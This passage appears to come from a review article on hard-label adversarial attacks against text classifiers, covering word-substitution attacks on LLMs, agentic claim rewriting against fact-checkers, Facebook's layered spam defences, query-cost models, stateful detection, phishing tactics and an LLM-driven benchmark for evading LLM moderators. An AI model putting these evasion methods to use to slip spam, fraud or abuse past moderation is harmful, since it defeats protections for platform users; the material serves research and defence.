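On Yahoo questions, the attack had success rates of 88.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 93.5 percent against Qwen2.5, but neither model was accurate enough to deploy. Gemma 3 classified only a fifth of the unaltered questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 less than a quarter. Liang and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples. If that includes questions the model got wrong before the attack, the attack on Gemma 3 added about 8 percentage points to an error rate of 80 percent. If it excludes them, the attack worked on about 174 of 1,000 questions. Training Qwen2.5 on the task made it more accurate and much harder to attack.

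Guo and colleagues attacked larger models with their smallest budgets, 50 queries per film review and 200 per Yelp review. The attacks succeeded on 89.6 percent of film reviews against LLaMA 2, 96.6 percent against Vicuna and 71.7 percent against GPT-4o. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 63.1, 74.7 and 50.7 percent. It is unclear which model the GPT-4o figures describe, because the full name in the paper, GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, is that of a text-to-speech model.

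LBA changed 19.8 percent of the words in film reviews to fool this last victim, compared with 31.8 percent for the best rival attack. LBA's rate still amounts to about four words in a 20-word review. In one successful attack on LLaMA 2, LBA changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks". Guo and colleagues present this as an example of superior fluency, and it may be more fluent than what the other attacks produced.

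Ten volunteers read film reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT. They gave the original label to 70.4 percent of the short reviews and 90.6 percent of the long IMDB reviews. The attack had probably changed the meaning of some short reviews that count as successes. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with the original label for 66.2 percent of LBA's short reviews. That result is harder to interpret because the same altered words might also fool GPT-4o.

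The victim models in all three papers are generations behind those that companies deploy in December 2026. LLaMA 2 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and the Gemma and Qwen models are tiny by current standards. The experiments show that word substitutions can work on a prompted language model, but not how often they would work on a current one.

### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

Many deployed systems process a text in several steps. An automated fact-checker, for instance, takes a claim, searches for evidence, and compares the two. The wording of the claim affects both the search results and the comparison, and someone who sees only "true" or "false" can't tell which step caused an error.

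Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, argue that word-level attacks on single models miss such systems. Their attacker uses a language model to rewrite the whole claim. It sees only the verdict and is limited to ten queries per claim. Automatic checks are supposed to ensure that each rewrite keeps the claim's meaning. They tested four fact-checkers on 500 political claims, most of them false, and tried to change verdicts from true to false and from false to true.

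| System | How it finds evidence | Accuracy before | Rewriting succeeds | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Verifact | Google search | 82.4% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ICL | Google search | 71.2% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching | 61.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

The last column, where word-level attacks do very poorly, compares the attacks on unequal terms, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. Because the fact-checkers gave no confidence scores, the four word-level attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, searched on a stand-in model, and only their finished texts were tried on the real systems, whereas the rewriting attack could query those systems directly.

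Bethany and colleagues try to separate the two advantages by testing a simpler version of their attack that never refines its instructions. It still succeeds on 14.6 to 35.9 percent of claims on the three modern systems, but it also queries the real systems, so the test doesn't separate the two advantages. A fairer comparison would have been with a hard-label attack such as LimeAttack or PivotAttack, run directly on the real systems. Such an attack might well fail too with only ten queries, but they didn't test one.

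The 97 percent success rate against ClaimBuster, an older system, also needs careful interpretation, because Bethany and colleagues counted its frequent "not enough information" replies as errors and therefore as successes for the attacker. For someone spreading a false claim, that reply is better than "false" but not as good as "true". Liang and colleagues dropped non-answers from their results. When language models supply the labels, the way non-answers are counted can change a success rate considerably.

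The successful rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the original statements. They often contained words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". Adding "reportedly" to a false statement can make it true, in which case a fact-checker is right to change its verdict. People helped to calibrate the automatic checks, but they did not review the successful rewrites.

When a language model first put each claim into simpler words, the attack's success rate fell from 30.4 to 10.6 percent on ICL and from 20.0 to 10.4 percent on Perplexity, so the systems were easier to protect than the table might suggest. The study's main point, that a fact-checker can fail when searching for evidence as well as when reaching a verdict, is plausible, but the study tested only four systems and ran the experiment once.

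### An investigator with only labels

Hard-label access also has uses other than attacks. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical investigator who finds a text classifier on the web with no documentation. The classifier returns only 0 or 1, and the investigator wants to know what each label means.

The investigator has a language model write sentences about a wide range of words and sorts them by the label the classifier gives them. From each group, the investigator chooses representative sentences, preferring those that keep their label when reworded. To measure this, the investigator turns a sentence into numbers, adds random noise, turns the result back into a sentence, and queries the classifier again. The more noise it takes to change the label, the further the sentence lies from the threshold. An attacker, by contrast, looks for texts near the threshold.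 Finally, a language model proposes short descriptions of what the sentences have in common, and a second model checks how many fit each description.

Du and colleagues tried this on five public classifiers, for emotion, sentiment, spam, toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a language model's safety rules). New sentences generated for a label received that label 92 percent of the time on average. The descriptions of the labels were less reliable. They were nearly perfect for the emotion classifier, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. But the method produced "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for jailbreaks, and few people would guess from these what the classifiers do. Generating sentences that consistently get the right label is therefore not always enough to learn what the label means.

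They also examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face and concluded that label 0 meant negative and label 1 meant positive. The sentences for label 0 were closest to "very negative" in the known sentiment classifier, with a similarity of 0.36, but their similarity to the spam classifier's label for legitimate messages was almost as high, at 0.31. They had no documentation to check the conclusion against.

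Hard-label access suits this investigator better than it suits most attackers, because the investigator can send any sentence, has no reason to hide, and doesn't need any particular text to get past the classifier. Du and colleagues set no query budget. Even so, the lack of scores was again an assumption of the experiment.

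## Facebook's spam defences and the missing label

Papers on hard-label attacks often name social networks as a target but rarely describe how the filters work. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's. One co-author, David Freeman, worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The paper's example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with text that tempts people to click a link.

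According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most research papers would describe this case as a simple loop in which a single classifier blocks or allows each version of the post and the spammer sees the decision at once. Facebook's system differs in almost every respect.

### The four layers

Facebook's defences form a funnel with four layers, and the spammer has to get past all of them.

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a script or bot is carrying out the action. The check covers reading as well as posting, and visitors who have not logged in as well as those who have.
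2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, and most abuse comes from fake or hijacked ones. Facebook checks whether the poster obtained the right to post legitimately.
3. **Activity.** Spammers behave differently from ordinary users. Facebook looks at how an account interacts with other people, which actions it takes and how fast.
4. **Application.** Here classifiers examine the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other things that Facebook prohibits.

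The text classifiers that researchers attack belong to the application layer, which Facebook regards as its last line of defence. The automation layer matters more to a hard-label attacker because, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, it "automatically prevents" black-box attacks that query the system repeatedly over short time frames. An attacker could slow down, but posting one version every ten minutes would take 58 hours for 350 queries. It would also leave 350 near-identical posts on one account, which the activity layer might catch.

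"Automatically prevents" is probably too strong. The case study contains no figures on how many attacks each layer stops, and outsiders can't check the claim. *David Freeman, Facebook*, a USENIX conference biography, lists Freeman's specialisms as fake engagement, scraping and automation detection. He therefore knew the upper layers well, but may have given them more weight than a colleague who built hate-speech classifiers would have.

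Fake accounts certainly get through the access layer. Facebook (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, said the best way to fight them is to stop them at creation. Yet Meta, in its *Scam Protection Center*, reports removing 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. In a report for the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5 percent of Facebook's daily users in that quarter.

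### A block without a reason

A spammer blocked on Facebook typically can't tell which layer caught them, whereas in the laboratory a changed label means that the new wording changed the classifier's decision. If the spammer replaces a word and Facebook blocks the post again, the classifier may still classify it as spam, or the new wording may be fine and the account may have become suspicious. The layers also share information. When a fake-account detector flags an account as suspicious, but without enough certainty to block it, Facebook may allow that account fewer actions.

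A separate component then chooses the response. Facebook may ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is hard for bots), or wait and see. The same input may draw different responses at different times, for reasons the attacker can't control.

To illustrate how this would hurt a hard-label attack, suppose the upper layers block 30 percent of an attacker's posts at random. An attacker who attributes every block to the wording will discard 30 percent of the wordings that the classifier would have allowed. They could check by posting each wording three times, since an allowed wording would be blocked all three times only 2.7 percent of the time. But each repetition risks another block, and real blocks are not random. Facebook probably trusts an account less after its first block, so a second block is even weaker evidence about the text.

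Some blocks are mistakes. In the fall of 2026, Meta restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate, and each time blamed errors in its systems, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. An attacker testing wordings at that time would have drawn wrong conclusions about which ones the system normally blocks.

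A post that stays up is ambiguous too, because Facebook can limit its reach without removing it. In 2025 Facebook acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and inauthentic behaviour, partly by demoting their comments and showing their posts to fewer people, according to The Nightly's *Meta removes 10 million Facebook profiles in effort to combat spam*. Meta's guideline on *content posted by repeat violators of our policies* also limits the distribution of posts by people who open several accounts to get around the rules. A spammer whose post is online but hardly visible would label it "allowed" and keep a wording that doesn't work.

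However, Meta says in *Restricting accounts* that it notifies users whenever it removes their content, and users can look up their past violations. The notification gives them something close to a label, though it may come late because Meta sends some posts to human reviewers, as *How technology detects violations* explains.

Explanations are less reliable when Meta disables a whole account. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments for its first case about disabled accounts. Many commenters said they never learned why they lost their accounts, according to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common this is.

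### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues sort machine-learning systems by what their users can see and do.

- The source code of an **open** system is public. Their example is the language model GPT-2.
- The users of a **closed** system can't inspect its code or components, but they can normally choose the input and observe the output. Some closed systems, such as Google Translate, are free to use, while others charge a fee or limit queries.
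- The ordinary users of an **invisible** system get at most late or indirect feedback, which other systems may have influenced. They may not know whether anything happened, when, why, or what changed.

Whether a system is invisible depends on who is using it. Facebook's engineers can see what their spam defences do, but spammers can't. A commercial moderation API is a closed system to the newspaper that rents it, while the newspaper's filter may be invisible to a reader who posts comments.

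The hard-label setting describes a closed system that returns only a label. Researchers who apply their results to a platform like Facebook assume that a system whose labels the attacker never sees behaves the same way. If a forum rents its spam filter, an attacker might be able to open an account with the vendor and practise on the same model. This probably isn't possible with Facebook, because Meta's own teams train its models.

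### What Meta has said since

The case study dates from December 2022, and Meta has been changing its system. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company will switch to the new systems only where they consistently outperform the existing ones. Neither document mentions the four layers, so Facebook may have reorganised them.

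The newer systems still use more than the content of a post. In one of Meta's examples, AI stopped an account theft after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless by itself. Meta's AI also uses posting patterns to detect impersonators. An attacker who changes only the wording of a post does not change these signals.

### Blocked queries cost more than allowed ones

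Papers on text attacks usually count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, accept this for a paid API, where every query costs the same fee. On a platform that punishes bad posts, they argue, the attacker pays much more for a query that the classifier flags as prohibited. They write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

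Here c₀ is the small cost of sending any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one, such as the risk of losing the account. Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album but restricts accounts after a few violations. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from rules like these that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

They tested five hard-label attacks on image classifiers and found that at least half of the queries were flagged in every case, and up to 84 percent in one. They then modified the attacks to send fewer flagged queries and more harmless ones. One comparison used a commercial detector of explicit images:

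| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed, at 7 flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS, modified | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The original attack uses fewer queries, but the modified one needs half as many accounts. The last column is calculated because the detector was a paid service that expects explicit images and doesn't punish anyone for sending them. The figure of seven comes from Meta's rules, under which the seventh violation stops a user from posting for one day. An attacker could therefore wait a day instead of opening a new account.

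*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that some of these modified attacks send millions of allowed queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can make them expensive overall. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both counts, so that readers can weigh each kind of query for their own system.

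For text attacks, the share of blocked queries depends on where the search begins. HQA-Attack starts from a wording that the classifier allows and restores original words, so the platform would block its queries mainly when a restored word made the classifier flag the text again. PivotAttack starts from the original text, which the platform blocks, and looks for words that keep the label unchanged in more than 85 percent of masked versions, so the platform would block most of its queries. An attack that needs fewer queries may therefore not save its user many accounts.

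### Fourteen accounts for one text

The following illustration uses invented numbers, except for the 350 queries, which is the budget that Liu and colleagues allowed on Google and Alibaba. Suppose that a platform blocks 40 percent of the queries and suspends an account after ten blocks. Then

$$\frac{350 \times 0.40}{10} = \frac{140}{10} = 14$$

so one altered text costs 14 accounts. By comparison, an attack with 100 queries, 85 of them blocked, would cost nine accounts. It uses less than a third of the queries but almost two thirds of the accounts.

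Ten blocks is a plausible limit, but Meta's rules are not clear enough to confirm it. Meta gives an account a "strike" for most violations. According to *Restricting accounts*, a user can't post for one day after seven strikes, three days after eight, seven days after nine, and 30 days after ten or more. But *Disabling accounts* states that Meta may restrict an account for 30 days or remove it after five strikes. The Oversight Board criticised this contradiction. With a limit of five, producing the altered text would use up 28 accounts. But not every content removal leads to a strike, so an account might survive more than ten blocks.

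An attacker with a single account could try to wait for each restriction to expire. If every block led to a strike, 140 blocks would take more than ten years, and Meta would probably disable the account long before then.

Opening new accounts is also risky, because Meta disables accounts that people create to get around its restrictions. In the Oversight Board's case, a man had threatened a journalist on Instagram, and Meta disabled his other accounts along with the main one. If one person opens fourteen accounts in succession and posts versions of the same text from all of them, Meta may disable them before each has been blocked ten times.

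Whether needing 14 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. A spammer with thousands of fake accounts can use 14 to develop a text and then send many copies of it. Someone who wants to insult one person probably wouldn't go to the trouble.

### Comparing queries over time

A service can also look for attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such a defence for hard-label attacks on images. They call it stateful because it keeps a history, whereas an ordinary classifier judges every input in isolation. It works as follows:

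1. The service stores each account's recent queries as lists of numbers, which a separate neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists.
2. For each new query, the service calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar queries in the account's history.
3. If this average falls below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary images would cause a false alarm.

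They ran two attacks against the defence. The boundary attack used an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial image and triggered 288 detections. The other, NES, used 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so producing one image would use up hundreds or thousands of accounts. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to this detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison.

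With the same settings, however, the detector could catch an attack of 350 queries at most seven times, and it would miss any attack of fewer than 50 queries. A service could compare each query with fewer earlier ones, but it would then have to count only closer matches to avoid extra false alarms.

Chen and colleagues used only 32-by-32-pixel images, but the idea should suit text attacks in one respect. These attacks aim for texts close to the original, so many of their queries will also resemble one another, and a detector could measure this with a sentence encoder. A similarity check also counts allowed queries, so an attacker can't avoid it by replacing blocked queries with more harmless ones.

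Later work has exposed several weaknesses:

- **Attackers adapt.** Chen and colleagues already tried an attacker who brightens or rotates each image before sending it, so that successive queries look less alike. Their defence still detected these attacks at least a hundred times on average. A later detector, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the size of their changes until no two queries are similar enough to raise an alarm.
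- **Many accounts.** *Blacklight* (2020) notes that the detector of Chen and colleagues clears its history after each detection and so catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries. A persistent attacker with enough accounts can carry on.
- **False alarms.** Harmless queries can resemble each other too. On a platform where people wish each other a happy birthday, near-duplicates are normal. Meta's users post billions of items a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means a million mistakes for every billion posts.
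- **Attacks prepared elsewhere.** If the attacker submits only a finished text, the platform has nothing to compare it with.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) addresses attacks that have evaded similarity checks, including Blacklight's. Its detector also tracks how the model's confidence scores change from one query to the next, because successive scores are related during an attack. A provider can use these scores even if it shows users only labels.

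It is unclear how many platforms compare queries like this. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues still described such defences as something platforms might adopt. They thought any security-critical system probably at least bans users who send many flagged queries.

### What practitioners say about access

Facebook is one very large company, and its defences may be unusual. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly in Europe and North America. They asked what outsiders can do with the participants' systems.

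In the most common arrangement, reported by 32.8 percent of participants, outsiders could send queries and see the outputs but had no access to the model's parameters or training data. This matches the black-box access that researchers assume. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access, and 7.4 percent let them send queries without seeing the outputs. A quarter of the participants did not answer all the relevant questions. Among those who did, about 44 percent reported black-box access.

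Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider can send:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most text attacks have budgets of 100 to 1,000 queries, but few systems in practice set their limits in that range. An attack with 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24 percent of these systems. Cutting the budget to 100 queries would add at most 4.8 percentage points, while an attack that needed only a handful of queries could reach another 15.5 percent.

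The survey covers AI systems of every kind, not only text classifiers, and relies on what participants reported about their own employers. It also doesn't show whether real systems return scores or only labels, because Grosse and colleagues dropped a planned question about confidence scores after test runs. The question didn't fit all the kinds of AI in the sample.

### Where the simple loop fits

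The query-and-answer loop is therefore realistic for many systems. Besides chatbots with a single filter, it fits a small forum that runs each comment through one commercial classifier and immediately rejects any that score too high. If the forum doesn't penalise failed attempts, the number of queries is also a fairly good measure of the attacker's effort.

Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a company's size and the access or the number of queries it gives outsiders, so their survey doesn't support the conclusion that only small companies are exposed. They did not ask how many layers of defence a system has, which is probably the biggest difference between Facebook and a small forum.

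The loop can reappear even on Facebook. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the application layer to be small in scale and to come from real users. Someone who types an insult by hand, from an account they have used for years, gives the automation, access and activity layers little to catch. If Meta removes the comment and notifies them, they can reword it and try again. Under the rules in *Restricting accounts*, they could do this about six times before the next strike stopped them from posting for a day. Of the attacks described so far, only the claim-rewriting attack by Bethany and colleagues, which is limited to ten queries, works with a similar number of attempts.

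## What attackers were observed to do

A Facebook user who rewords a removed insult a few times by hand is attacking a text classifier, but without the search algorithms that hard-label papers assume. Companies seldom publish what attackers send them, so it is hard to tell whether real attackers use such algorithms.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search finds only reports that use those words, so the researchers also asked a cybersecurity company what its analysts were seeing.

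### Phishing pages that left a detector uncertain

A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors type in their passwords. The cybersecurity company sells a detector that examines screenshots of web pages. It combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the page with known sites and look for forms. Together they produce a confidence score. The company automatically blocks or allows most pages and sends those with an uncertain score to human analysts.

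Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers copied most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had found 100, after inspecting about 4,600. The detector had been uncertain about the pages they discarded for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

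They found these tactics in the 100 pages:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Altered "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. The most common tactics make the text in an image harder for software to read. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and the tricks require no more than an ordinary image editor.

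Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the attackers computed gradients, but say they cannot be certain. A blurred logo could be a lucky guess or the result of an automated search, and only the attacker knows which. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The sample also excludes what would have been the most successful attacks, phishing pages that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. The 100 pages had only partly succeeded, since the company was about to show them to an analyst. The researchers judged the pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to see, though an ordinary-looking page that confused the detector might have made them suspicious.

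The study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers, because a plain-text comment has no logo to blur or crop. But it does show that a phisher could learn the detector's decision only by subscribing to the company's product, visiting their own page and waiting for the company to add it to a blocklist. The phisher would see no scores, as hard-label papers assume, but the decision would come far too slowly for a search with hundreds of queries.

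### Tricks in the text of phishing emails

Phishing emails are closer to the laboratory case, because spam filters read their text. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails from 2024 that users had reported to Signal Spam, a French organisation. It compared each email's source code with what the recipient saw.

In 47 percent of the emails, the main message was a picture, which left little text to classify. In 31 percent, the sender encoded parts of the content in a standard format that a simple filter may not decode. In 29 percent, the HTML was malformed, probably to disrupt the software that extracts the text. In 21 percent, the email included a harmless plain-text version that differed from the one the recipient saw.

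With these tactics, the filter and the reader receive different texts. The formal definition of a hard-label attack assumes that both receive the same altered text x′, so it doesn't cover most of what these phishers did.

Two tactics resemble laboratory attacks more closely. In 15 percent of the emails, the sender hid passages of ordinary writing, such as news articles, apparently to make the email look legitimate to a classifier. One email out of 386 contained look-alike characters, which TextBugger also uses.

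Dalmiere and colleagues then ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Emails with encoded content tended to get lower spam scores, while those with malformed HTML tended to get higher ones. If the senders had tested their emails against a similar filter, they would presumably have fixed the HTML. However, they may have been trying to evade other filters, and the SpamAssassin rules, from 2025, were newer than the emails.

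Synonym substitution is not among the ten tactics that Dalmiere and colleagues counted. This doesn't show that phishers avoid it, because the analysts looked for hidden content, odd characters and broken structure. If a phisher had replaced "verify" with "confirm" to get past a filter, the email would have shown none of these signs.

### A contest scored by queries

A finished phishing page doesn't show how much work went into it. Apruzzese and colleagues could study effort more directly in a contest that security practitioners ran from August 6 to September 17, 2021. Contestants received the HTML of ten phishing pages and had to change it so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as a success.

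A perfect score was therefore 70, and four teams reached it. The organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors once takes 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full rounds.

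The winning attack used 47 percent fewer queries than the one in third place, and most papers on hard-label attacks measure effort in queries. But the winners were two researchers from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day of the 42-day contest, whereas the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, but 84 person-days against 12 is a sevenfold difference, and even that assumes everyone worked throughout. The organisers logged submissions but not individual queries, so nobody can tell what the winners did before day 31.

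The winners saved queries by using detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team's attack used 31 times as many queries, but it was automated and probably took little human effort.

The winners used few queries because the rules rewarded it. A public leaderboard showed how many queries each team had used. The Kaspersky researchers said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the team submitted nine fully successful pages only seven hours after the 343-query solution appeared. But they think the team might have trained a copy if there had been no leaderboard.

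Outside a contest, the better choice depends on the price of queries and how the platform responds to blocked posts. At a dollar per 1,000 queries, roughly what Google's moderation service charges for short texts, the fourth team would have paid about $10, much less than 12 days of an expert's time would cost. The winners' approach would make more sense on a platform that suspends accounts after a few blocked posts.

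The contest can't show how many queries a hard-label attacker needs, because the contestants saw probabilities and knew the exact threshold. With labels alone, they would probably have needed more queries, more expertise or both.

Expertise also helped in a 2020 malware contest, where attackers again saw the detectors' probabilities. Entrants first built detectors, and the winning one included a layer meant to catch attackers who query it repeatedly. It stopped 77 percent of the malicious programs submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program, which they described as a known, simple technique.

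### Disguised posts on Chinese platforms

The attacker in hard-label papers most closely resembles someone who wants to get a harmful text past a classifier. For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Alibaba, collected such people's texts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each text had passed a platform's moderation, and a user had later reported it. A language model then selected the texts that seemed deliberately disguised, and moderation specialists recorded what each one meant.

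The collection contains 5,002 texts, about 1,000 in each of five categories: advertising that lures users to other services, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Their writers used words that sound alike, split or decorated characters, metaphors, and slang that only certain communities understand.

A word-by-word synonym search would not find most of these disguises. A word that sounds like the original isn't on the laboratory attacker's list of synonyms, and the sentence encoder may give it a low score even though a Chinese reader understands it at once. These writers expect readers to work out the meaning, which the laboratory attacker tries to keep plain. They can also replace a whole sentence with a metaphor, which no series of single-word swaps would produce.

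Jian and colleagues first gave the 5,002 texts, unchanged, to seven leading language models and asked them to pass or block each one. On average, the models missed 38.4 percent. The writers had disguised their texts to get past other moderation systems, so this figure measures how well human disguises work against a classifier the writer has never tried.

They then simulated attackers who keep revising. The 5,002 texts fall into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises, and the simulation treats each group as a unit:

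1. A language model rewrites every text in the group according to one shared set of instructions.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewritten text and gives a short reason.
3. A language model compares each rewritten text with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recover the harmful meaning.
4. A language model works out what went wrong and proposes new instructions, which replace the old ones only if the group's score improves.

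The score rewards texts that pass and remain understandable:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i c_i$$

Here n is the number of texts in the group, bᵢ is 1 if text i passed and 0 if the moderator blocked it, and cᵢ is the readability rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the final results, a rewritten text counts as a success if it passed and cᵢ is at least 0.5 (a rating of 3).

After 12 rounds, the average success rate was 80.3 percent:

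| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Evasion after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |

Attacks succeeded least often in the abuse category, at 62.5 percent, and most often in pornography, at 91.7 percent. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

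Each text went to the moderator only about a dozen times, compared with 100 to 1,000 queries in most synonym attacks. But a group contains 22 texts on average, so the shared instructions drew on nearly 300 verdicts. A spammer with many similar advertisements could learn this way, but someone with a single insult could not.

The simulated attacker also had more information than a hard-label attacker. Its success depended on pass-or-block verdicts, but the model that revised the instructions could also read the moderator's reasons. A reason may identify the phrase that got a text blocked, which platforms seldom tell their users. The success rate would probably have been lower with verdicts alone.

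The results depend heavily on which model rewrites the texts. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chosen partly because it refuses fewer such requests. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 73.0 percent. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 39.9 percent, hardly better than leaving the texts unchanged. GPT-5.5 reached 12.3 percent, mostly because it refused or produced harmless text.

An attacker with a vendor account may be able to practise on a different model from the one the platform uses, without querying the target at all. Jian and colleagues took texts optimised against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini and gave them to another of the three. Between 48.7 and 55.4 percent still succeeded, whereas the three models had missed between 31.7 and 37.1 percent of the texts in their original form.

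Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound, but their check with human readers doesn't quite support this. People reviewed 272 texts that had counted as successes and found that 228, or 84 percent, still conveyed the harmful meaning. Applying that share to the seven leading models would reduce the success rate from 80.3 percent to about 67 percent. People also recognised the meaning in 77 percent of the texts that had passed the moderator but received a low readability rating, so the automatic rating missed some real successes. But these would make up the difference only if most of the texts that didn't count as successes had passed the moderator.

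Two further choices favour the attacker. The moderators were instructed to pass a text when the evidence was insufficient. A stricter moderator would probably have blocked more, but Jian and colleagues did not measure how many harmless posts it would also have blocked. The attacker's best instructions were chosen using the same texts on which success was reported, so they might work less well on new texts.

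### Cases described as real-world attacks

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real attacks on machine learning. Most came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques and case studies run by the American research organisation MITRE. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ATLAS as drawing on real cases and red-team demonstrations, in which security testers play the attacker.

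Raff and colleagues wanted to keep the two apart. They call an attack real if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and if the person behind it meant harm. They discuss eight cases:

| Case | Who was behind it |
|---|---|
| Malware that passed the Cylance antivirus product | Outside researchers, who told the company |
| Emails that evaded Proofpoint's spam filter | Outside researchers, who told the company |
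| Exposed training data of a facial recognition service | An outside party, who reported the leak |
| Copying a machine translation model | Academics |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics |
| A sound that fools speaker verification | Academics |
| Fraud against a Chinese government tax system | Criminals |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google |

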